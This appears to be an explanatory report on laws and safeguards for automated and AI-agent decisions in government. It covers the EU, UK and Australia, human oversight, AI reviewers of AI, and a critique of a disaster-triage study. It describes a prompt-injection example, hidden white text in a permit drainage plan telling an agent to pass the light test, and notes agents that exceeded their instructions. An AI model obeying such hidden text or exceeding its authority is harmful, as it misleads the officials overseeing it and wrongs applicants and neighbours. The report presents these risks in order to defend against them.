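The last row gives agencies a reason to launch systems early. A new benefits system launched in November 2027 does not have to comply until August 2030, but one launched a month or so later must comply from its first day. The amendment also moved AI in machinery, which would include many rescue robots, out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

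Article 86 of the Act creates its own right to an explanation. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask the organisation what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as those an official makes with a machine's advice. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

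It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that it belongs to a chapter on market surveillance, which the amendment did not postpone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems on the annex's list do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who relies on the article before then will probably face a dispute over whether it applies.

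### Britain replaces the ban with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, still need either explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

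A public body therefore no longer needs a law permitting automation before it lets a computer refuse applications, unless it uses sensitive data. It still needs the ordinary legal power to decide the application. The change matters less for disability benefits, because those decisions nearly always involve health data.

The 2025 Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply to an agency whose official approves every decision without reading it. Ministers can make regulations about which involvement counts as meaningful. The main loss for the public is that under the British rule a person usually has to object after an automated decision, whereas the EU rule requires the agency to justify the automation before it begins.

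### Australia: many provisions and no general law

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. By 2024 its federal laws contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, many without any safeguards, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Their paper, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, is about a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability.

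As introduced, the bill would let the head of the agency arrange for computers to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which section 35a reserves for humans in Germany. Brennan and her co-authors know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows this. The bill names some provisions that the agency could automate, and the minister could add any other provision in the Act. If an added provision requires judgement, the minister would only have to be satisfied that automating it is appropriate.

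The government's explanatory memorandum says automation would help the scheme provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". It leaves some provisions for the minister to add later because the computer systems may still be in design. Brennan and colleagues see this as a reason to wait, since Parliament cannot judge whether a decision is suitable for automation until the system can be shown to work.

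Only the agency's head could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and the head could not delegate that power to staff. In a scheme of this size, one person could correct only a small share of the errors. The bill would not require the head to consider requests to replace a decision. The memorandum describes human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check, but the bill does not require it.

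The agency's planned assessment tool, I-CAN version 6, raises the same problem. Staff would interview the person and enter the answers, and the tool would generate a funding plan. Staff could not change the plan, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Under proposed rules, the Administrative Review Tribunal could likewise order a new assessment but not change the plan. The UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* concluded that the computer would make the final decision. A spokesperson for the agency had said the tool was "not an automated system" because trained assessors carry out the assessments, but it would probably count as one under the CJEU's test.

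Brennan and colleagues would allow a discretionary decision to be automated only when the decision clearly benefits the person affected. CMS similarly lets software approve Medicare requests but not deny them. By contrast, every example of automation in the Australian memorandum is the rejection of a claim.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024, following the Robodebt Royal Commission, but had published no recommendations by May 2026. The Attorney-General is to lead the government's work on regulation, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

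On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on automated decisions. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and offer a right to fast review. More than 80% of the roughly 760 people Chaney surveyed were uncomfortable with government making automated decisions about them, but all were constituents from a single electorate. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, so this one may be most useful as a standard for judging the government's own framework.

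### One suspended restaurant licence under each law

Imagine that a city puts thermometers in restaurants' cold rooms. If a reading stays above 8°C for four hours, a fixed-rule program suspends the restaurant's licence and emails the owner. One Friday evening a thermometer breaks. The food is still cold, but the restaurant has to close for the weekend.

| Law | May the program suspend the licence? | What must the city tell the owner? | Who can step in? |
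|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Only if a law permits automation and leaves no choice about suspending | The reasons, unless the circumstances make them unnecessary | An official, if the owner reports facts the program missed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if a law authorises it and adds safeguards | Which data the program used, and how | A person at the city, if the owner asks |
| EU AI Act | The Act does not restrict it | Nothing | Nobody |
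| UK, 2025 Act | Yes, with safeguards | Information about the decision | A person at the city, if the owner asks |
| Australia, no general law | Only if the licensing law provides for it | Whatever the licensing law requires | Whoever the licensing law names |
| Australia, Chaney's bill | Yes, with safeguards | That it uses automation | A person with an override, if the decision is high-risk |

Australian states and councils regulate restaurants, so the last two rows assume that a federal agency does it instead. Under a clause like the one in the NDIS bill, the owner would have to rely on the head of the agency choosing to look into the thermometer.

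The GDPR and the British rules were written to protect personal data, so they cover people but not companies and fit business regulation poorly. An owner who holds the licence in their own name can arguably use them, but a family company next door with the same broken thermometer cannot.

The AI Act does not apply because a fixed temperature limit is not AI. A system that learned to predict food poisoning from the readings would be AI, but probably not high-risk, since the annex does not list restaurant licences. The European Union regulation of 2026 mentions tools that score permit and licence applications as an example of "other AI systems".

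In Germany, whether the city could automate the suspension would depend on the wording of the licensing law. If the law says officials "may" suspend a licence, they have to weigh closure against a warning or a repair order, so the city cannot automate the decision. If the law instead required suspension whenever food is too warm for four hours, the owner could have the suspension overturned by proving that the food was cold. But if a high thermometer reading were enough to require suspension, the decision would comply with the rule even though the thermometer was broken. Whether the city owes the owner anything for the lost weekend is a separate question of liability.

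### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

The city could avoid much of this by having an inspector approve each suspension, but Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such arrangements often make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement.

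Green first objects that people oversee algorithms badly. They are prone to automation bias, and when they override an algorithm, they often replace a good recommendation with a worse one. The AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness does not reliably prevent it.

The second objection, which follows from the first, is that if officials and the public believe a human will catch the errors, an agency can introduce a flawed system that they would otherwise have rejected. The oversight makes the system look legitimate without making it safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, so the legal requirement for oversight creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

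In the restaurant case, the inspector's screen might show "9°C for four hours" and a button to approve the suspension. The inspector has only the reading that triggered the proposal, so even a careful inspector cannot tell that the thermometer is broken. The city can now say that a human decides every case, but the owner is no better off and may have lost a legal right under Article 22.

Green proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the system. Here, the city would have to test how often its thermometers fail and whether inspectors notice, then put the results to its elected council.

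### Replies to Green

The law has changed since Green wrote. Under the SCHUFA judgment and the British definition, an approval that merely repeats the machine's output may no longer count as a human decision. This closes a loophole but does not make reviewers better at finding errors.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how to organise their work accordingly. Laux separates people whose approval is part of the decision from people who correct it afterwards, because the two jobs need different safeguards. An inspector who approves hundreds of suspensions needs safeguards against approving them out of habit, while one who hears complaints needs time and access to new facts.

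Democratic approval has weaknesses too. A clear basis in law did not make the results of Australia's aged-care algorithm clinically right. Cabinet approved the Robodebt proposal after officials had misled colleagues who were preparing it. Publishing the evidence, as Green demands, might have exposed that deception, but a vote without good evidence would only have added another approval. Testing also costs money, and a small city may lack the staff for it.

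Another approach adds managerial controls inside the agency to the usual accountability to courts and parliaments. The legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng sets it out in the book *Combatting the Code*, which AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) discusses. Managers can act before anyone complains, for example by checking whether one model of thermometer triggers an unusual number of suspensions. But the officials who defended Robodebt were also managers, so someone outside the agency needs to be able to see the results of these controls.

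Green's argument is most persuasive when an agency justifies adopting a system it has not tested by pointing to human oversight. It is weaker as a reason to eliminate human review, which Green does not propose. Even with a thorough approval process, the city needs an inspector on duty on a Friday night with a second thermometer and the authority to lift a restaurant's suspension.

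## AI agents acting for government agencies

The program that suspended the restaurant's licence could only compare a temperature with a limit. An AI agent could also read the licensing law, email the owner, judge whether a repair invoice proves that the thermometer was faulty, and lift the suspension. Most such agents run on large language models, machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text. Governments now have to decide how much of a case an agent may handle before a person reviews it. At least one US official says his department no longer has the staff to check everything.

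### What an agent adds to an automated decision

Older systems usually automate one step, such as calculating a payment. Manuel Kilian of the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin says agents let governments "move from automating individual tasks to delivering entire outcomes" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2026).

Each new ability lets an agent make new kinds of mistakes. An agent that reads files can overlook a page. An agent that interprets rules may read the word "reasonable" strictly for one applicant and generously for the next, whereas a fixed-rule program applies one reading of the law, which anyone with the code can check against the statute. An agent that deals with the public is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a message or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the agency. If an agent can enter decisions in the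 official system, these mistakes can take effect before a person sees them.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent handles a case in five steps and gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole case right about 90% of the time:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

A supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy per step while one case in ten contained a mistake.

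### One permit application from start to finish

Suppose a homeowner, Ana, asks her council for permission to build a bedroom onto the back of her house. The law says an extension may cover at most 30 square metres and must not unreasonably reduce the light next door. The council gives the application to an AI agent.

| What the agent does | Authority it needs | What the council should record | Can the council undo it? |
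|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the application and the land register | Access to this property's records only | Which documents it read, in which versions | There is little to undo, unless private data leaks |
| Asks Ana for a drainage plan | Power to request documents the law requires | The message and the reason for it | Partly, because Ana may already have paid for the plan |
| Checks the floor area | Nothing further | The measurement and the rule | Yes, by measuring again |
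| Judges the effect on the neighbour's light | Legal power to exercise discretion | The neighbour's objection and the reasons for the judgement | Yes, until the decision goes out |
| Enters an approval and tells Ana | Legal power to grant permits | The responsible official and the version of the agent | Easily, but only until building starts |

Assessing the floor area requires no discretion, but assessing the light does, so a law like Germany's section 35a would prevent the agent from deciding the case alone. The Australian researchers' test, whether the decision clearly benefits the person affected, helps little here because an approval benefits Ana at her neighbour's expense.

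Approval is the hardest step to reverse, but the council can make reversal easier by having the permit take effect a week after the decision. This delays Ana by only a week, and it gives the neighbour time to object and an official time to review the decision before anyone pours concrete.

Detailed records also help detect prompt injection. Ana's architect could add a line of white text to the drainage plan's white background, telling the agent to treat the light test as passed. An official looking at the plan would not see it. If the council keeps a copy of all the text the agent read, it can find the line later.

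### What agencies use agents for now

Most of the documented uses involve drafting, searching or sorting. In one government department, an agent sorts incoming letters and works out which legal provisions apply to a query (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, 2026). The British government has introduced two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England (Eichler, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, 2026). Basia Sall, chief data officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has said that AI is shortening the agency's licensing reviews, though this does not mean that AI grants the licences (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026).

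*State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some US states now use AI in processing unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. The AI's role could range from putting a claim in the right queue to refusing it, and a claimant can't know which safeguards apply without knowing whether a person or the AI decided.

An agent can determine an outcome just by sorting letters. If it picks the wrong legal provision for a letter, an official may carefully answer the wrong question. The official might notice the mistake by reading the original letter, but probably couldn't from the agent's summary alone.

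US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The inventory covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many of these systems are agents. In October 2026 the government announced $83 million for four technology projects at the State, Agriculture and Transportation departments, including agentic AI and faster environmental reviews (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*).

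For now, organisations describe themselves as cautious. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with staff at 25 companies, public bodies and universities in 11 countries, none of whom reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a checkpoint, where a person must review or approve its work. A Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), adds that organisations commonly require approval for steps they cannot reverse, such as making payments or deleting data. The researchers contacted 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk may be more careful than the rest. The study also relies on the organisations' own accounts of their controls and did not measure how well those controls work.

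### The argument that there are too few people to approve every case

Keeping a human in the loop is the usual safeguard for AI agents. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that this was "untenable" because staff and contractor cuts had left too few people to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He said agents would have to do the work and report back.

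Rojas proposed giving agents "minimal privileges, minimal role" and letting them run without a person only where the agency has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks, and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Under his proposal, the agency would monitor the agents continuously and verify the authority of every request, even those from inside the network. He also wanted suppliers to build better AI into their products and the country to agree on regulation, as it had for railways and nuclear energy.

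Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He supported keeping humans in the loop and worried mainly about AI's threat to security. "If you're going to give a gun to a child," he said, "you are still responsible for the consequences."

Rojas's limits would contain the damage from an agent that hackers had taken over or that strayed outside its task. They would protect Ana much less, because an agent with access only to her file and the permit system could still misjudge the light and refuse her. An agency that adopts his approach for decisions about people therefore needs a way to check the decisions as well as the network.

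His point about staffing is harder to dismiss. Take an invented agency that decides 100,000 applications a year and has one part-time reviewer with 50,000 minutes to spend on them. If the reviewer must approve every case, each one gets half a minute:

50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5

A reviewer who spends half a minute on each of 100,000 cases can do little more than click. Ten minutes is enough to read a simple file, but in the same total time the reviewer could check only 5,000 cases, and nobody would look at the other 95,000.

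Approving only the irreversible steps would save time in work where such steps are rare. It helps less with permits, because every application ends in a decision that may be hard to reverse. The agency could delay when its decisions take effect, as Ana's council did, but a person or a system would still have to find the bad decisions during the delay.

### The case for AI that reviews other AI

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that another AI system could do much of this work. The argument starts from what Caputo calls the *capability-accountability trap*, in which governments need experts to deal with complicated matters, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to tell whether the experts are right.

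According to Caputo, American law has settled this conflict three times, with expert commissions for the railways, general rules of procedure after the Great Depression, and judicial deference to agencies on complex science. Each time, courts looked more at whether an agency had followed the right steps and less at whether its decision was correct. The Supreme Court has recently taken power back from expert agencies, which Caputo thinks makes government easier to understand but less able to do its job.

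The proposed fourth settlement would use AI to make complicated decisions easier to check. A second system could examine every decision instead of a sample, compare similar cases, watch for changes over time and send doubtful files to a person. Caputo argues that the realistic alternative to such AI review is often no review at all. Officials could then concentrate on hard cases and on choices between competing values. Caputo says AI should help explain those choices but should not make them.

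To see what this could add, return to the agency with 100,000 decisions and suppose 2,000 are wrong. If its reviewer picks 5,000 files at random, about 100 of the errors will be among them. Now suppose an AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 3% of the 98,000 right ones:

(2,000 × 0.80) + (98,000 × 0.03) = 4,540

The human reviewer has time to read all 4,540 flagged files, which include 1,600 of the errors. That is sixteen times as many errors as before, for less work. The figures are invented, though, and Caputo makes a legal and theoretical argument and did not test such a reviewer in an agency.

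AI review could also make decisions more consistent. Caputo points out that when a court corrects one human official, hundreds of colleagues may carry on as before, while a correction to a shared AI system applies to every later case. This also means that a bad correction affects all of those cases.

### When both systems share a fault

The gain depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the system it reviews. If the agency uses the same language model for both jobs, or gives both the same outdated guidance, they may misread the same rule. Suppose one shared misreading causes 1,500 of the 2,000 errors, and the AI reviewer accepts all of those. It still catches 80% of the other 500:

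500 × 0.80 = 400

Two systems have now approved the remaining 1,600 wrong decisions. A manager who measures quality by how often the systems agree will overestimate how well the agency is doing.

People can also make the same mistake as one another, as the staff behind Australia's unlawful payment cancellations did. An AI reviewer using the department's outdated business rules would have approved every cancellation, but one that checked each case against the current legislation might have flagged in April 2022 that nobody was considering whether to cancel.

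Agencies can make shared faults less likely by using a different model for the review and giving it the original documents without the first agent's summary. They can also slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. But these measures only test for errors somebody has thought of, so people should also read some cases that no system has flagged.

In the example, the AI reviewer now flags only 3,340 files, which leaves the person time for 1,660 more. If the person chooses these at random from all the decisions, about 25 will contain the shared misreading:

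1,660 × (1,500 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 25

Someone who knows the law and sees the same mistake 25 times has a good chance of recognising it as systemic, and the agency can then look for all 1,500 instances.

### Records for courts and applicants

An AI reviewer's findings are of little use to Ana if the council keeps them to itself. Caputo would require agencies to keep a *Model and System Dossier* on any AI they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, and who is responsible for it. It would also record whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. An agency could check this by looking for officials who never disagree with the AI, or who approve files faster than anyone could read them.

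The dossier would have to include a log of changes, because a supplier can update a model without any change in the law. If Ana's council approved 80% of extensions in May and 65% in June, after an update, applicants would face a stricter test under the same statute. Caputo would treat such a *material model change* much like a change to the rule itself, requiring the agency to give notice and explain the expected effects.

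If agencies followed a defined audit regime with independent verification, courts would in return presume that the technical parts of the agencies' decisions were reasonable. Caputo calls this *deference to audit*. Internal audit units, the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general would do the auditing, and a central body would review the most important systems.

This would encourage agencies to test their systems, but it could be hard on individuals. A system can pass an audit with 98% accuracy and still be wrong about Ana. She could challenge the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, but she would probably need an expert she cannot afford. Besides an audit of the whole system, she needs a cheap way to contest the decision in her own case. Caputo also accepts that the plan would fail if auditing costs rose as fast as the systems' complexity, since the dossier would then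 only add paperwork.

The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, offers more modest guidance for state and local agencies. Its *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. For Ana's permit, ownership would mean a named person looks after the agent for as long as it is in use. An accessible audit trail would let an official who is not a programmer follow the case from the first document to the decision.

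The playbook is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. It is not for agencies that buy a general AI tool for all their staff. Teams that cannot meet every goal should record which ones they have not met and why, and plan how to meet them. This record could be valuable after a failure because it shows which risks managers knew about when they launched the agent.

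### Tying an agent to a person and to the law

A log can show that a particular agent issued Ana's permit without showing whether the agent had the legal authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *legal attribution gap*. Existing technical protocols can confirm an agent's identity and its permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does or whether that person could validly authorize it.

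Their proposed solution, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would work in four steps:

1. A registry lists each agent and ties it to at least one identified legal person, such as the council.
2. A *smart legal instrument*, a legal document that software can apply, sets out what the agent may do. Cryptography binds the document to the agent.
3. Whenever the agent tries to act, software checks the action against the instrument and the law in force at that moment.
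4. The responsible person can revoke the agent's authority, which the paper describes as a legal kill switch.

If the instrument covered only extensions of up to 30 square metres, the check would stop the agent from approving a 35-square-metre extension. It would help less with judging the effect on the neighbour's light, because someone would still have to interpret "unreasonably".

AULA might have caught the Australian payment cancellations on the day the law changed. But someone would first have had to turn the amendment into an instruction that a person must decide whether to cancel a payment, and the department's staff had misread the amendment.

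Blycha and her co-authors argue that an economy in which people and machines both take part cannot work without infrastructure of this kind. That is a very strong claim for a design whose open questions still include how secure it is, who controls the registry and whether it works. Estonia has announced a smaller step in this direction, a plan to give AI agents digital identities so that the government can track their decisions, according to Aldane in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

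Attribution becomes harder when several agents share a case. One agent might read Ana's plans, another assess the light and a third issue the permit. Blycha and colleagues ask who resolves conflicts between agents and what chain of command the agents follow. The OECD's definition of agentic AI describes such systems, in which multiple agents coordinate over long periods.

According to *Governing with agentic AI*, an OECD working group of government officials is considering how governments should use AI agents in practice, and how they can keep AI safe, secure and trustworthy when it acts on their behalf. The members do not expect the same answer in every country, but they agree that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

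### Why an official still has to answer

If the agent wrongly refuses Ana's permit and the AI reviewer agrees, a council committee can obtain their logs, but it cannot discipline either system or make it pay compensation. Neither system can therefore be accountable in Bovens's sense.

The council cannot shift the responsibility to the software. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that an agent's unpredictability is no defence, because agents in published incidents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. On this view, a responsible official could authorise an agent only with limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

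Even without having read Ana's file, the official would answer for choosing the agent, deciding which steps it could take alone, testing the AI reviewer and acting on the results. If an agency removes case-by-case approval because it has too few staff, whoever made that choice should have to show what replaced it.

Ana also needs someone with the time and legal power to review her case and grant the permit. The official the council names as responsible must be able to pause the agent. If only the supplier can pause it, that official may become a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

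## AI compared with people in simulated disaster decisions

Ana's council can hold back a permit for a week while someone checks it, but rescuers have to act within hours of an earthquake. If a system made more accurate decisions than people under that pressure, an emergency service would find it hard to refuse, even if nobody could fully explain its choices. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* that their learning system was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters, and 60.94% more stable than software that relied on AI judgements alone. The study, from Cranfield University in England, used pictures and social media posts from past disasters. Both percentages are relative improvements, and most of the gain in stability seems to come from how the researchers calculated it.

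### Five decisions in a row

The system breaks a disaster decision into five *levels*, which together make up a *scenario*. At each level, a piece of evidence arrives and an *enabler agent*, which is a classifier rather than an AI agent, gives every possible label a confidence score. A *decision maker* then sees the scores but not the evidence, and either picks a label or requests more data.

| Level | Evidence | Possible labels | Classifier's F1 score |
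|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social media post with a picture | Informative, or not informative | 0.82 |
| 2 | Social media post with a picture | Affected individuals, infrastructure and utility damage, rescue and volunteering efforts, or other relevant information | 0.74 |
| 3 | Social media post with a picture | Severe damage, or little or no damage | 0.73 |
| 4 | Satellite image | Major damage, or no damage | Above 0.99 |
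| 5 | Drone image | Building destroyed, or no damage | 0.65 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

Suppose someone posts a photo of a collapsed block of flats and writes that people are trapped inside. At level 1, the classifier scores "informative" at 0.90, and the decision maker picks it. The level 2 scores are closer, at 0.48 for "affected individuals" and 0.45 for "infrastructure and utility damage", because the text is about people and the photo shows a building. The decision maker picks "affected individuals", then "severe damage" at level 3, "major damage" for a satellite image and "building destroyed" for a drone image. That last label is the final decision, and the system does not choose which rescuers to send or where.

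### How the researchers trained and tested the system

The posts came from a collection of 16,058 tweets about seven disasters in 2017. The satellite collection had 22,068 pairs of images taken before and after 19 disasters, and the drone collection had 4,494 pictures taken after Hurricane Michael. All this material already had labels, and a decision counted as correct if it matched the label.

Both parts of the system use machine learning. The classifiers are built on ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition network, so current models might well do better. The decision maker learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. It gained 1 point for a correct label, lost 5 for a wrong one and lost 1 for requesting more data, which it could do up to five times per level. After 80 million training steps, the researchers evaluated it on 1,809 scenarios.

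The researchers compared the AI with a simple benchmark program that always picks the label with the highest confidence score, and with 61 people who used the website Disaster Maestro. The people saw the same kinds of pictures and posts and had the same choices and scoring, but they did not see the classifiers' scores. The researchers asked each person to complete at least two scenarios after a tutorial, and the group completed 421 in total.

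The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, LinkedIn and personal contacts, partly by searching for disaster hashtags. Of the 61 participants, 30 had volunteered in disasters, 19 were victims, and 12 were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations. Fifty-two were Indian. Participants did not need professional training, so the study does not compare AI with trained responders as a group.

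The stakeholders got 65.2% of decisions right, the victims 65.8% and the volunteers 61.3%. If the quiz measured skill in managing disasters, the stakeholders, who do that work, should have scored higher than the victims. The quiz may mostly have measured how well participants could guess the label someone else had given a picture, though twelve people are too few to be sure.

### What the two percentages measure

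The learning system got 88% of its decisions right, the benchmark program 82.01% and the people 63.34%. The comparison with people is a ratio:

88 ÷ 63.34 ≈ 1.389

The 38.93% in the headline is a relative difference. In percentage points, the gap is 24.66, or about 25 more correct decisions in every hundred. The system and the benchmark differ by only 6 points. Blind guessing would get about 45% right, since four levels have two possible labels each and one has four.

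The 88% accuracy is for single decisions. A scenario has five levels, so if errors are independent, the system gets a whole scenario right only about 53% of the time.

Dcruz and colleagues report a much better figure, 1,736 perfect scenarios out of 1,809, or 96%. But they also report an average score of 1.4 points per scenario, and the two results cannot describe the same test. With 1,736 perfect scores of 5, the average would be about 3.8 even if the system had answered every question in the other 73 scenarios wrongly. The average of 1.4 does fit five decisions that are each 88% accurate:

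5 × (0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 5) = 1.4

The stability figure compares the system with the benchmark program, not with people. It is the relative fall in the *standard deviation* of accuracy, a measure of how far results typically lie from their average, from 0.3841 to 0.15. These two numbers do not seem to measure the same thing. If each of the benchmark's answers counts as 1 or 0 and 82.01% are right, the standard deviation is exactly the published one:

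√(0.8201 × 0.1799) ≈ 0.3841

The same calculation for the learning system gives 0.325, more than twice the published 0.15. Averaging the five answers in each scenario first brings it close to the published figure:

0.325 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.145

Averages vary less than single answers, just as the share of heads in five coin tosses varies less than the result of one toss. The standard deviation of the system's single answers is about 15% lower than that of people's single answers, and this difference reflects only the system's higher accuracy.

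This comparison tests whether a learned way of using the classifiers' scores beats picking the highest one. A learned method could do better because it can account for a classifier's weaknesses. For instance, the level 5 classifier found only 47% of the destroyed buildings, so it makes sense to choose "destroyed" even when another category scores somewhat higher. The comparison does not test whether the five-level structure helps, because the benchmark program went through the same levels with the same classifiers. Testing that would have required a system that used the same evidence without the levels.

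### An answer key that the system had learned

The researchers merged some of the original labels to simplify the task. "Minor damage" became "major damage" at level 4, which used satellite images, and "no damage" at level 5, which used drone images. A house with a few missing roof tiles would therefore have major damage at level 4 and no damage at level 5. A classifier can learn both conventions from thousands of examples, but a person who correctly sees minor damage has no suitable label and could lose 5 points for a sensible answer. The tutorial gave participants far less practice than the classifiers had.

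The tweets' labels were crowdsourced, and Dcruz and colleagues acknowledge that they are noisy. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* used more reliable reference answers for simulated accidents in Germany. A group of experienced emergency physicians assessed every invented patient in several stages and agreed on how urgently each needed care. Physicians can also be wrong, but a responder who disagrees with their shared assessment has probably made an important mistake.

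The test also favoured the system because the training and test material came from the same disasters, and because the researchers used validation scenarios both to choose the decision maker's settings and to report its results. Accuracy could well be lower in a new disaster in a country whose buildings look different from above.

These advantages probably explain much of the 25-point gap, though nobody can say how much. The system may still be better than an untrained person at sorting thousands of pictures into fixed categories, which would be useful after a hurricane.

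### What the quiz leaves out

Each level draws its evidence at random, so a post about an earthquake in Mexico may be followed by a satellite image of a different disaster. The five decisions therefore never provide combined information about one place. Choosing "Gather additional data" does not help, because it replaces the image with an unrelated one, whereas a rescue team that was unsure about a roof would send the drone back over the same roof.

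The trained system never requested more data in the final comparison, while people did so about 10% of the time. Dcruz and colleagues count this as efficiency, but the scoring rule suggests otherwise. A decision maker that is 60% sure can expect to lose more by answering than the 1 point a request costs:

0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 5 = −1.4

The next picture would usually be easier. In a real disaster, a system that never asks for a second look would worry its operators.

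Conditions never change during a scenario, so aftershocks don't bring down more buildings and choices don't affect what happens next. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a position paper on AI agents that map disasters from satellite data, proposes replaying archived emergencies before any live use. A replay could give the system the images in the order they originally arrived, with the same gaps. The paper argues that current evidence justifies only assistive roles for such agents, partly because a confident wrong map does more harm than a late one. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, emergency managers in Florida were more tolerant of errors and would work with 50% accuracy if the information came within a day.

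The quiz also involves no physical work. In a disaster, someone has to reach the casualties before they can do *triage*, which means quickly deciding who needs care first. For *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, British researchers sent teams of eleven police, fire or ambulance staff into a simulated major incident with 37 casualties, 33 of them played by actors.

Machines have faced a similar test in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final, in which a simulated tornado had hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in cellars, some slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots.

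Under the rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition*, judges score four tasks separately: finding casualties, making a quick first assessment, examining injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. This also divides the work into stages, but with real bodies in a real place. A separate exercise scores how well the machines work with medics. RoboScout won the prize by beating the other teams, which doesn't show that it would beat medics working alone.

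Teams' scores in the previous year's round varied widely between runs. In DARPA's *Systems Competition* results for 2025, the leading team, DART, scored 536 points in one run and 192 in the other, while a lower-placed team, UAS-DTU, went from 109 to 278. The score was the number of correctly identified injury components minus penalties for wrong answers, so part of the variation may come from how many injuries there were to find. Even so, a team's average score would poorly predict how its machines would do in the next disaster.

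### Newer models and the sorting of patients

In 2026 researchers tested language models on triage with far more cases than the Cranfield study, though mostly with hospital patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven models' decisions with those of 25 physicians on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The two highest-scoring models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the physician's urgency level 61.7% of the time. The study scored the models by their agreement with the physicians, so a model that noticed an illness the physician had missed would lose marks, and the study could not have shown AI outperforming the physicians.

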